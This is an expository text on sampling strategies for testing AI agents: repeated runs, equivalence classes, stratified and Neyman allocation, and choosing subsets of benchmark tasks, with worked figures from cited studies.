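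Showing that an agent handles an input reliably enough is harder than making it fail once. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for inputs with too few runs to decide. If the agent should succeed at least 90 percent of the time, ten successes in ten runs are inconclusive, because AgentAssay's 95 percent confidence interval (the Wilson interval) extends down to 72 percent. The lower end reaches 90 percent only after 35 successes in a row. Detecting a 10-point drop in the success rate after an update takes about 100 runs per input, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 10 percent risk of missing the drop. In Bhardwaj's experiments, stopping as soon as the evidence was strong enough reduced the number of runs by 78 percent.

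Repeats are much less useful for estimating the failure rate of a whole class. If a tester draws m inputs at random from the class and runs each r times, the variance of the estimated rate is

σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(mr)

Repeating the same inputs reduces only the part of the variance that comes from differences between runs, while adding inputs reduces both parts. If the total number of runs, mr, is fixed, the second term stays the same however the tester divides them, so the estimate is most precise when each run uses a different input (r = 1). The table shows the standard error (the square root of the variance) for 100 runs in a class with a failure rate of 20 percent.

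| How the tester uses 100 runs | All variation between runs | Half and half | All variation between inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 inputs, once each | 4 points | 4 points | 4 points |
| 20 inputs, 5 times each | 4 points | 7 points | 9 points |
| 1 input, 100 times | 4 points | 28 points | 40 points |

The bottom row shows one representative per class, tested very thoroughly. This method works well if the inputs are equally likely to fail. If they aren't, even 100 runs don't make it reliable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using models to rate language learners, likewise notes that agreement between repeats of one prompt supports conclusions only about that prompt and model.

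Testing new inputs is also at least as good as rerunning one input for finding a first failure. If a fifth of the requests always fail and the rest never do, testing five different requests finds a failure with probability 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67, while running one request five times finds one with probability 0.20. If every request fails in a fifth of its runs, both approaches give 0.67.

Testers who run an input several times should not count each run as a separate test. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the effect of this mistake with 16 models on 99 programming problems. Counting five runs of each problem as separate tests made the confidence interval for new problems about half as wide as it should have been. Unlimited repeats could have narrowed the correct interval by at most 23 percent, because about 80 percent of problems either passed every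 time or failed every time. The models wrote each program in one step, without tools, so agents may vary more between runs.

Repeats make more sense when new inputs are expensive. Zhou and colleagues give the best number of runs per input as

√[(σ_w²/σ_b²) × (cost of a new input / cost of a run)]

If results vary as much between requests as between runs of the same request, and a new request costs as much to write and check as nine runs, the best number of runs per request is three. For a support team with a log of real requests, most of the cost of adding one is deciding what the agent should have done with it, which may take much longer for a long complaint than for a password reset.

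### Which member to pick

A tester who can test only a few inputs from each class still has to choose which ones. The table shows four options for conversational requests with a single task and partial context.

| Choice | Example | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| A typical member | Morning! I can't get in, can you give me a new password? | Finding failures that many users would meet |
| A random member | Whatever the log supplies, perhaps "pw not working again" | Estimating the failure rate |
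| A case near the border | I can't get in. It's Jonas Meyer from accounts, can you give me a new password? | Finding errors where the right behavior changes |
| The member farthest from earlier tests | A long account of a bad morning, with the request in the last line | Adding variety |

Typical members of a class are easy to write, but testers tend to word them clearly, and the developers have probably already tried something similar. A pass on a typical member therefore shows little about the rest of the class, though a failure is important.

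The formulas for class-based testing assume that each test is drawn at random from its class, so they apply only when the inputs are chosen that way. Testers should draw from real requests if possible, because inputs written by a language model also reflect that model's tendencies.

Border cases did best by far in Reid's avionics study, but the classes in that study had exact numerical edges. Whether a request from "Jonas Meyer from accounts" is partial or complete, by contrast, depends on whether the agent needs an account name or can look one up. The tester has to decide what the agent should do before running such a case. Otherwise, a failure may show only that the policy was undecided. Border cases also don't measure the average failure rate, so the tester should report them separately.

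*Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (Yoon, Feldt and Yoo, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on picking distant inputs. The study tested 46 prompt templates (fixed instructions with gaps for the user's text) on tasks such as arithmetic, logic puzzles and sorting reviews. Each template had a pool of up to 1,000 inputs with known answers. The models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, had no tools, so this is indirect evidence about agents.

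Their method draws some candidates from the pool and measures the distance from each candidate to its nearest neighbor among the inputs already tested. It runs the candidate for which this distance is largest, then repeats the process. The most successful of the distances they tried within this method uses file compression. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance is

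[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Two nearly identical texts take up little more space together than one does alone, so their distance is close to 0. Unrelated texts have a distance close to 1.

The researchers compared distance-based order with random order on the same pool of inputs. Their measure, the average percentage of failure detection, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when failing inputs come earlier. Random order scores about 50. Distance-based order improved the score by 7.24 percent on average, or about 3.6 points. In a pool of 100 inputs, the average failing input would come up three or four tests sooner.

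The values behind this average differ widely between tasks. The table shows four of the tasks, along with a second distance measure that uses a language model to compare meanings.

| Task | Random order | Distance by compression | Distance by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions to a destination | 48.3 | 82.6 | 48.7 |
| Counting objects | 50.6 | 60.3 | 26.1 |
| Sorting encyclopedia entries by topic | 50.1 | 51.9 | 66.6 |
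| Logic puzzles with three objects | 49.9 | 35.6 | 45.5 |

Compression distance did worse than random order on 17 of the 46 tasks, though often by less than a point. The method assumes that failing inputs lie close together in a few regions, so that spreading the tests out reaches those regions sooner. This assumption fails if the distance measures something unrelated to the failures. In the counting task, for example, a list of fruit and a list of furniture differ in meaning but pose the same difficulty.

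Yoon and colleagues also tried ignoring failed inputs when measuring distances, so that later tests avoid only the regions where the model has passed. With the compression distance, this helped on 32 tasks, but the average gain was just under 1 percent. They argue that several similar failures help a developer see a pattern. Similar failures do seem useful for repairing a prompt, but less so for counting different problems.

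An average gain of three or four tests in 100 is too small to justify relying on distance alone, especially when a tester cannot know in advance which distance suits the task. Selecting by distance may still be worthwhile for a team with a large log and an expensive oracle, since choosing 500 inputs out of 1,000 took only 67 seconds. For most testers, random members of the class are the better default, with a few border cases added where a mistake would be serious.

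### The objection that agents have no stable classes

Some researchers doubt that agents have equivalence classes in which one input can stand for the rest. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them. One is that testers can divide a system's relevant behavior into equivalence classes. They argue that this assumption holds less well for agents, because an agent produces a sequence of actions instead of a single output. Each action changes the situation for the next, and several plans may be acceptable, so two prompts that appear to belong to the same class may lead to different behavior.

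One example is a planning agent that proposes two reassignments of military units. The first moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The second removes the unit that screens the main force, an hour before that force moves. A tester who puts both in a class called "unit reassignments" and tries only one could miss the dangerous kind.

Taken alone, the example shows a badly drawn class, and a tester who divided reassignments by their consequences would separate the two. Richard and colleagues anticipate this reply, pointing out that a tester cannot tell from a list of units and data sources which reassignments the agent might invent by combining them. This difficulty is serious when the classes describe the agent's actions. It is smaller when they describe users' requests, because a tester can at least collect and sort those.

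The objection also applies to repeated runs. The formulas assume that runs are independent draws from a stable process, but an agent that remembers earlier conversations may change between tests. A tester can avoid this by restoring the same memory and records before each run, but the results then describe the agent only in that state.

Richard and colleagues inferred these problems from existing literature and did not test any agents. The measurements partly support their inference. Results differ between runs and between rewordings often enough to make a single test unreliable. But Yagubyan's agents usually chose the same tools in the same order, so behavior within a class is not arbitrary.

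A tester can accept much of the objection and still use classes by treating each one as a group to sample from, as a pollster samples separately from each age group without assuming that all 30-year-olds vote alike. The tester then estimates the class's failure rate instead of concluding that the class works. If 20 randomly chosen members each pass one run, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the class's failure rate is below 14 percent. This holds however much the members differ, provided that the agent has not changed.

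This approach requires more than one test per class. Sampling also cannot cover requests that are absent from the tester's source, or rule out a rare disaster. Richard and colleagues suggest a similar approach for narrow roles, borrowed from automated driving. Testers declare the conditions under which a system may operate, then sample from those conditions. They warn that an adversary will try to create situations outside the declared conditions.

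### Splitting and merging classes

Test results can show that a class contains two kinds of request. The following steps use them to redraw the classes.

1. Draw ten members of the class at random and run each five times, restoring the same records before every run.
2. Read the failures. Move any request that belongs in another class, and correct any mistakes by the oracle.
3. Estimate the variance between inputs and the variance between runs.
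4. If the members have similar failure rates, keep the class. If they differ, look for a feature that the failing requests share and the others lack.
5. Test that feature on new requests, ten with it and ten without.
6. Split the class if the difference holds up. If no feature explains the failures, keep the class and test more of its members.
7. Merge classes that have similar failure rates and call for the same behavior, unless a failure in one would do more harm.
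8. Estimate the failure rates of the new classes from requests that played no part in drawing them.

For the second step, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) provides a useful test of whether requests belong to the same class. It treats two requests as equivalent if they should lead to the same final state, whatever the agent does on the way. Within a class, the final states need only be of the same kind, since two senders who each ask for a password reset need different passwords reset.

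Inputs on which all runs agree are also worth checking, because the runs can be consistently wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports 61 combinations of model and hard question on which the runs behaved consistently. The scoring program marked 52 of them wrong, though about 30 percent of those 52 were correct answers in an unexpected form.

The third step needs only simple arithmetic. Suppose a tester runs ten complete, conversational requests five times each. Seven never fail, one fails every time and two fail four times, so the average failure rate is 26 percent. The tester multiplies each request's failure rate by its success rate and by 5/4, to correct for having only five runs. The average of these products, 0.04, estimates σ_w². The failure rates of the ten requests have a variance of 0.178. Part of that is chance variation between runs, so the tester subtracts σ_w²/5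 and gets 0.17 for σ_b². About 80 percent of the variation therefore lies between inputs, and the tester should look for what causes some requests to fail more than others.

The three failing requests might all concern shared accounts, such as the one at the front desk. The tester should treat this as a guess, because ten requests have many features and one of them could match the failures by chance. A feature that each request has with a probability of one half would be present in all three failures and absent from all seven passes only about once in 1,000 times. With 100 such features, the chance of at least one perfect match is nearly one in ten. The tester can check the guess with new requests. If eight of ten requests about shared accounts fail, and one of ten about personal accounts, shared accounts should become a class.

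In the experiment with tool-calling prompts, Qwen2.5 72B seemed to behave erratically across wordings of the same problem until the researchers isolated the clause about the answer's format. Dividing prompts by that clause would be a good split because it would explain most of the disagreement, whereas length or politeness might explain none of it.

Testing ten members of a class will not uncover every kind of request hidden in it. If the agent always fails on 5 percent of a class, a random sample of ten requests will miss all of those failures 60 percent of the time. Classes in which a failure would have serious consequences therefore need a larger first sample.

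Merging classes saves tests but needs similar caution. If 3 of 30 requests fail in one class and 4 of 30 in another, the true failure rates could differ by almost 20 percentage points. Technical and conversational requests with complete context are reasonable candidates for merging, because the agent should do the same thing with both, and casual wording made no significant difference in *Lost in the Request*. Requests with complete and partial context should stay in separate classes even if their failure rates match, because they need different oracles.

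The last step needs fresh requests because the tester defined the new classes from failures that had already happened. In the example, the three requests about shared accounts failed in 13 of 15 runs, or 87 percent, and the tester noticed shared accounts because those requests failed so often. The next ten will probably fail somewhat less often. A change to the agent's model, instructions or tools can make members of a class behave more or less alike, so after each change the tester should rerun a few members of every class before going back to a single representative.

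## Choosing tasks from agent benchmarks by class, by difficulty or at random

Several agent benchmarks publish which tasks each agent passed, so researchers can, without running an agent, compare ways of choosing tasks. They apply a selection rule to the list of tasks and compare an agent's recorded results on the chosen tasks with its results on an equal number of random tasks. They can also check how closely the agent's success rate on each selection matches its rate on the whole benchmark.

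Such a replay takes little compute to repeat, but it treats the recorded results as the agent's true performance. Agents' results vary between runs, so a selection that matches the published score exactly may still misstate the agent's average performance.

### Fourteen ways to choose tasks

*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) replayed results from ten benchmarks with 45 to 607 tasks each. The tasks include fixing software bugs, solving contest problems, browsing websites and helping airline customers. Each benchmark had results for 12 to 101 agents. The same model with different surrounding software counted as separate agents.

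The study compared fourteen strategies for choosing 10, 20 or 50 percent of a benchmark's tasks without using any agent's results. One was random sampling, and the table describes five of the others.

| Strategy | How it chooses tasks |
|---|---|
| Classes (Category Partition) | Crosses properties such as the software project, the presence of an error message and the length of the text, then takes one task from each class in turn, longest first |
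| Clusters (Round Robin) | Groups tasks with similar text, then takes one from each group in turn, starting with varied vocabulary and error traces |
| Borders (Boundary Value) | Takes the tasks farthest from the typical one in some feature, such as length or amount of code |
| Distance (Adaptive Random) | Takes the task whose text is least like the tasks already chosen |
| Judged difficulty (Factor-Based LLM-as-Judge) | Has a language model rate several aspects of each task's difficulty from 1 to 4, then takes the hardest first |

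The remaining eight choose by length, by differences in vocabulary, or by other versions of the difficulty ratings.

The border strategy selects unusual tasks rather than tasks at a limit, such as the edge of an age range. On five of the ten benchmarks, its published figures are the same as those for choosing the longest tasks, so the two strategies probably chose the same tasks there.

### Estimating the success rate

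The first measure was the gap between an agent's success rate on the chosen tasks and its success rate on the whole benchmark. The table shows the median gap across agents, in percentage points, when each strategy chose 20 percent of the tasks.

| Benchmark | Random | Classes | Distance | Judged difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 25.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 13.7 |
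| SWE-Bench Pro | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 17.2 |
| SWE-bench Mini | 10.6 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 25.0 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 4.2 | 13.8 | 3.4 | 29.3 |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 7.7 | 4.1 | 6.9 | 18.0 |
| TAU-bench (airline customers) | 10.8 | 13.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing research) | 9.3 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 15.6 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 5.9 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 13.1 |
| Online-Mind2Web (websites) | 4.8 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 26.5 |

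Choosing by class had the lowest error of all fourteen strategies on five benchmarks and lower error than random sampling on seven. But on USACO, its error was more than three times that of random sampling.

The reason is probably that the strategy over-represents small classes. It divides SWE-bench Verified into 89 classes, 30 of which contain a single task, while the five largest contain 35 percent of all tasks. A selection of 100 tasks takes one from every class and then a second from eleven of them. The 30 single-task classes therefore supply 30 percent of the selection, although they make up 6 percent of the benchmark, and the five largest supply at most 10 percent.

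This is close to one test per class rather than proportional sampling, and Asgari and colleagues did not adjust the success rates for it. The distortions seem to have canceled out on SWE-bench Verified, but they did not on USACO, where the typical agent failed 74 percent of the chosen tasks and 61 percent of the whole benchmark.

Luck may also explain part of the strategy's lead. It chooses one fixed set of tasks per benchmark, and *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows that models tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so a set that happens to suit one agent will suit most of the others. The published significance test uses 298 pairs of agent and benchmark, but these come from only ten selections of tasks, and 101 of the pairs share the same 18 TerminalBench tasks.

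The figures for random sampling, by contrast, are averages over 100 draws. If errors are roughly normal, a single random draw has a smaller error than the average draw about 57 percent of the time. Single random draws would therefore beat the average on at least seven of ten benchmarks about one time in three, so seven wins are weak evidence that choosing tasks by class works better.

When half of all tasks were selected, choosing by class gave larger errors than random sampling on both benchmarks for which the paper reports figures. The errors were 2.8 points versus 1.6 on SWE-bench Verified, and 3.4 versus 2.1 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Adding tasks steadily reduces the error of a random sample, but it does not remove the distortion caused by selecting too many tasks from some classes.

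Choosing tasks by distance was more dependable. Its error, also averaged over 100 repetitions, was up to 2.3 points smaller than random sampling's on seven benchmarks and at most 0.3 points larger on the other three.

### Why classes can make an estimate more accurate

Classes can help an estimate even when they don't lead to more failures. Suppose again that class i makes up a share pᵢ of the tasks and has failure rate θᵢ, and that θ is the overall failure rate. The variance of a single random test's result is θ(1 − θ), which is the sum of two parts:

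W = p₁θ₁(1 − θ₁) + … + pₖθₖ(1 − θₖ)

B = p₁(θ₁ − θ)² + … + pₖ(θₖ − θ)²

W is the variance within classes, which comes from differences between inputs and between runs. B is the variance between the classes' failure rates. If a tester estimates θ from n random tests, the variance of the estimate is (W + B)/n.

A tester who uses classes can instead estimate each class's failure rate separately and average the results, weighted by the shares pᵢ. If class i receives nᵢ random tests, the variance is

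p₁²θ₁(1 − θ₁)/n₁ + … + pₖ²θₖ(1 − θₖ)/nₖ

Under proportional sampling, nᵢ = npᵢ, and the expression simplifies to W/n. Variation between classes does not contribute because each class has exactly its share of the tests, whereas a random sample may contain too many tasks from a difficult class. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) gives the general theorem for any average.

Proportional sampling helps more when the classes' failure rates are further apart. Suppose half of all requests contain one task and the agent fails on 10 percent of them, while the other half contain several tasks and it fails on 90 percent. Then the within-class variance W is 0.09 and the between-class variance B is 0.16. With 100 tests, the standard error is 5 percentage points under random sampling and 3 under proportional sampling. Splitting 36 tests equally between the classes is as accurate as running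 100 random tests.

Now suppose the failure rates are 15 and 25 percent. The classes clearly differ, but W is 0.1575 and B is only 0.0025. The standard error falls from 4.00 points to 3.97, which is equivalent to saving fewer than two tests in 100.

Real classes can be closer to the second case even when their failure rates look very different. Among Django bug reports in SWE-bench Verified that contained no error trace, Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed 9 of the 59 shortest and 7 of the 14 longest. These failure rates differ by 35 points, but dividing the 73 tasks by length would reduce the standard error by only about 6 percent because so few of them are long.

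### Sending more tests where results vary

Proportional sampling is not the most accurate way to divide the tests. A class in which every request passes needs few tests, while one in which half the requests fail needs many. The variance is smallest when

nᵢ is proportional to pᵢ × √(θᵢ(1 − θᵢ))

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. The square root is the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail result, which is 0.5 when half the requests fail and about 0.1 when 1 percent do. It is also small when nearly all requests fail, so the rule does not always favor the class with the highest failure rate. If tests cost more in some classes than in others, *ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system for evaluating Chinese language models, also divides by the square root of the cost.

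The table compares four ways of choosing 100 tests for the two versions of the support agent from the earlier example. The classes are one password reset, one repair booking, one of each, and any other combination. The last row is the Neyman allocation for the version that is weak on unusual requests. Errors are standard errors in percentage points, after weighting each class by its share of usage.

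| Tests per class | Error, weak on unusual requests | Failures found | Error, weak on password resets | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random from usage | 2.03 | 4.3 | 2.07 | 4.5 |
| 70, 20, 8, 2 (proportional) | 1.85 | 4.3 | 2.06 | 4.5 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 1.77 | 19.0 | 3.35 | 2.0 |
| 45, 28, 21, 6 | 1.55 | 9.1 | 2.51 | 3.2 |

If the tester has correctly judged where the agent is weak, the sampling plan in the last row gives a more accurate estimate than random sampling and finds twice as many failures. If the agent is weak on password resets instead, the plan gives a less accurate estimate than random sampling and finds fewer failures. Proportional sampling is the cautious choice because its error is never larger than that of random sampling. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) similarly shows that proportional sampling minimizes a worst-case bound on the error,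 and this bound requires no knowledge of the failure rates.

The weights are needed whenever the number of tests in each class is not proportional to the size of the class. A tester who ran 25 tests in each class and reported the unweighted result for the first version would put its failure rate at 19 percent instead of 4.3 percent.

The tester has to use the tests themselves to estimate how much results vary within each class, which, as *TS-Neyman* (2026) notes, turns the allocation into a series of decisions. Fang and colleagues first run 5 percent of each class as a pilot, but small pilots can mislead. A class with a failure rate of 10 percent will show no failures in five tests 59 percent of the time, and a tester who then assumes that its results never vary will stop testing it. Each class should therefore keep a minimum number of tests.

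Measured gains are modest. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a small model to guide the choice of exam questions for a larger one. Compared with random sampling, proportional sampling reduced the squared error to 91 percent and an approximate Neyman allocation reduced it to 84 percent. With the Neyman allocation, 84 questions gave about as accurate an estimate as 100 random ones.

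Fang and colleagues report that their system costs 70 percent less than running all 207,843 questions, and that its ranking of 50 models correlates at 0.96 with the full results. But they did not compare it with a random sample. If each question costs about the same, that budget would cover a random sample of roughly 62,000 questions, which would estimate a model's overall score to within a fraction of a point.

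### When random subsets do about as well

*MINCE* (Das, Patwari and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from sampling by class. The researchers tested seven language models on three question benchmarks, drawing 100 subsets by each of three methods: at random, in proportion to existing categories, and from clusters of similar text. The table gives the average error in percentage points across all three methods.

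| Benchmark | Questions in the subset | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 250 of 541 | 1.37 to 1.52 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1,500 of 14,042 | 0.85 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 400 of 1,319 | 1.48 to 1.59 |

Das and colleagues explain that subsets of this size leave little variance for classes to remove. That is true in absolute terms, but proportional sampling removes the same share of the variance, B/(W + B), at any subset size. The more basic reason is probably that the classes did not separate easy questions from hard ones well enough.

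Even useful classes would reduce sampling error only slightly on MMLU. For a model that answers 70 percent of the questions correctly, 1,500 random questions give an average error of about 0.89 points. If the model's accuracy varied between subjects with a standard deviation of 15 points, sampling each subject in proportion to its size would reduce the error to 0.84 points. The text clusters could reduce it even less, because they barely differed from one another by the researchers' own measure.

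The three benchmarks contain single questions, and a tester can run 1,500 of them. An agent test may allow only 20 tasks, so the same relative saving could matter more. But Ling and colleagues also found random sampling hard to beat on ten agent benchmarks. With 20 percent of the tasks, random subsets had an average error of 3.65 points, lower than that of any of the five existing selection methods they compared.

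Random sampling's main weakness is that it occasionally picks a very unrepresentative subset of tasks. Models tend to fail the same tasks, so a subset that is too easy raises nearly every score, and testing more models does not average out the error. Ling and colleagues therefore draw many random subsets and use a few cheap models to find the one that best matches a larger pool. This reduced the average error on the agent benchmarks to 3.14 points, but it requires running the cheap models on the pool.

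Carefully chosen questions can do worse than random ones. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) reported that 100 curated questions were enough to estimate a model's MMLU score accurately. Das and colleagues tried that set on their seven models and found an average error of 5.3 points, compared with 0.4 for their own subset of 1,500 questions. The larger subset has the advantage of size, but 100 random questions would also have a smaller expected error than the curated set, about 3.6 points for these models.

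One reason is that such methods learn from earlier models. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Taking a random sample and predicting the missing results by regression outperformed most of them. When the new models were stronger than the earlier ones, few methods beat the plain average of a random sample. Zhang and colleagues conclude that prediction fails when it is most needed, in evaluating new models of unknown ability. Their own corrected estimate consistently beat the sample average, but usually not by much.

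*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) found the same pattern when methods learned from weaker models and were tested on the strongest 30 percent. Random sampling beat every method except one that corrects for bias, and the difference between those two was too small to tell which was better.

These results are evidence against choosing tasks by how other models performed on them. They are less relevant to classes based on the tasks themselves, because the theorem for proportional sampling holds however strong the agent is.

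### Finding failures early

Asgari and colleagues also counted the failures among the chosen tasks. The table gives the median across agents when each strategy chose 20 percent of the tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks run | Random | Classes | Clusters | Judged difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 27.4 | 29.0 | 40.7 | 53.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 60 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
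| SWE-Bench Pro | 122 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 105.6 | 109.0 |
| SWE-bench Mini | 10 | 7.2 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| USACO | 62 | 37.2 | 46.0 | 42.2 | 53.0 |
| TerminalBench | 18 | 11.2 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| TAU-bench | 10 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| CORE-Bench | 9 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| GAIA | 33 | 17.1 | 19.0 | 17.2 | 23.0 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 48 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 39.6 | 44.0 |

Choosing tasks by judged difficulty found more failures than random sampling on every benchmark. When the medians are added up, it found 39 percent more, choosing by cluster found 22 percent more, and choosing by class found only 6 percent more. Choosing by distance found almost the same number as random sampling, which fits the small average gain that Yoon and colleagues measured for prompt templates.

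The cluster strategy probably leads because of how it picks tasks within each cluster. It starts with tasks that have varied vocabulary and error traces, which were apparently harder than average. The distance strategy uses the same description of the texts but doesn't have this preference, and it shows no similar lead.

Selecting tasks by judged difficulty had the largest relative advantage over random sampling when few tasks were selected. With 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it found 29 failures, while random sampling found 14. With 250 tasks, it found 94 and random sampling found 69. Rating the tasks of all ten benchmarks cost about $45 with Claude Sonnet 5 and less than $1 with GPT-4o mini, and the two models' ratings led to similar conclusions. The ratings can be reused for later agents.

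However, hard tasks cost more to run, and the advantage mostly disappears when both methods have the same budget. On SWE-bench Verified, the 50 tasks rated hardest cost $42 and exposed 29 failures, while 100 random tasks cost $45 and exposed 27. On SWE-bench Multilingual, 30 tasks with high difficulty ratings cost $33 and exposed 16 failures, while 60 random ones cost $37 and exposed 19. Judged difficulty is therefore most useful when the limit is the number of tests rather than money, for example because a person has to check each result.

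### Finding failures and estimating the success rate together

Testing an agent only on hard tasks underestimates its success rate on the full benchmark. GPT-5.2 Codex solved 47 of the 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the judge rated hardest, but 73 percent of all 500. The tester cannot correct this with weights, because the selection contains no results for the other 400 tasks.

A compromise is to use the ratings to form classes and draw tasks at random within each one. The agent failed 136 tasks in all, so it failed 53 percent of the 100 hardest and 21 percent of the other 400. A tester who draws 50 tasks from each group will find 37 failures on average, compared with 27 in a random sample of 100. Weighting the sample failure rates by 0.2 for the hardest tasks and 0.8 for the others gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate on all 500.

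The standard error of that estimate is 4.4 percentage points, slightly above the 4.0 of a random sample. Ten extra failures seem well worth that loss of precision. If an accurate estimate mattered most, the tester would draw about 20 tasks from the hard group and 80 from the rest. This lowers the standard error to 3.8 points but finds no more failures than random sampling.

### Choosing tasks by how earlier agents did

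A third aim in choosing tasks is to rank agents. A task that every agent passes or every agent fails cannot show which agent is better. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, therefore keeps only tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents passed. Pass-or-fail results vary most when the pass rate is near one half, which is also why Neyman allocation favors classes with failure rates near that value.

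Across eight benchmarks, this rule removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks wherever enough tasks fell in the range. The rank correlation between agents' order on the selected tasks and their order on the full benchmark averaged 0.91, where 1 means the same order. The same number of random tasks averaged 0.82, and tasks drawn evenly from ten levels of difficulty scored 0.88. Choosing the hardest tasks scored 0.64, so a selection that finds many failures may be poor for comparing agents.

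Random sampling and the other method both scored 0.98 on TerminalBench. On CORE-Bench, random sampling scored 0.78 against the other method's 0.90, and its worst draw scored only 0.59. A tester who draws only one random sample cannot tell whether it is a poor one.

Ndzomga's rule needs full test records from five to ten agents to start with, and from about fifteen for stable results. Someone testing a new support agent usually has no such records. Results from earlier versions of the same agent might work instead, but Ndzomga warns that a large jump in ability can make old difficulty estimates useless.

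The rule is also unsuited to the other two aims. Asgari and colleagues adapted it to choose the tasks with pass rates closest to 50 percent. On CORE-Bench, its error in estimating the success rate was 31 points, compared with 9 for random sampling. It found more failures than random sampling on SWE-bench Verified, where most agents pass most tasks, but 12 percent fewer over all ten benchmarks. On a hard benchmark, tasks with pass rates near 50 percent are easier than average, so choosing them finds fewer failures.

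Choosing tasks of middling difficulty can also distort cost estimates. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) found in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* that such tasks understated the cost of a full run on SWE-bench Mini by 20 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for random tasks. This method leaves out the hardest tasks, which cost an average of $4.38 per attempt, while the middling ones cost $2.59.

In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) chose tasks for computer-using agents by matching the whole pattern of earlier agents' results. They required a rank correlation of at least 0.95 for agents left out of the selection. For the OSWorld benchmark, 50 of 295 tasks were enough, but for its successor, OSWorld 2.0, they needed 52 of 63, so this method may remove few tasks from a benchmark that is already small.

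Small selections also make it hard to tell two agents apart. Srinivasan and Menzies show that a difference can be significant under a standard test only if the agents disagree on at least six tasks, even when every disagreement favors the same agent. With 48 tasks, the smallest detectable gap is therefore 6/48, or 12.5 percentage points. With ten tasks, which is 20 percent of TAU-bench, it would be 60 points.

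### From benchmark tasks to real requests

All these studies treat the score on the full benchmark as the correct value. But as Ndzomga notes, the benchmark's tasks are not a representative sample, so a selection could reproduce the benchmark score perfectly and still give a failure rate far from the one users experience.

A tester who knows how common each class is in real usage can correct part of this difference by keeping the failure rates measured on the benchmark and replacing the benchmark's shares pᵢ with those from a log of real requests. In the Django example, Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed on 15 percent of the shortest reports and 50 percent of the longest, or 22 percent overall for the two groups. For a company that receives equal numbers of reports from each group, the estimate would rise to 33 percent.

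This adjustment assumes that the benchmark's tasks resemble the company's own within each class. The assumption could fail if, for example, a long report in the benchmark describes one bug in detail while a long message from a customer mixes three complaints. Running the agent on a few dozen real requests from each class would show whether the benchmark's failure rates apply to the company's tasks.
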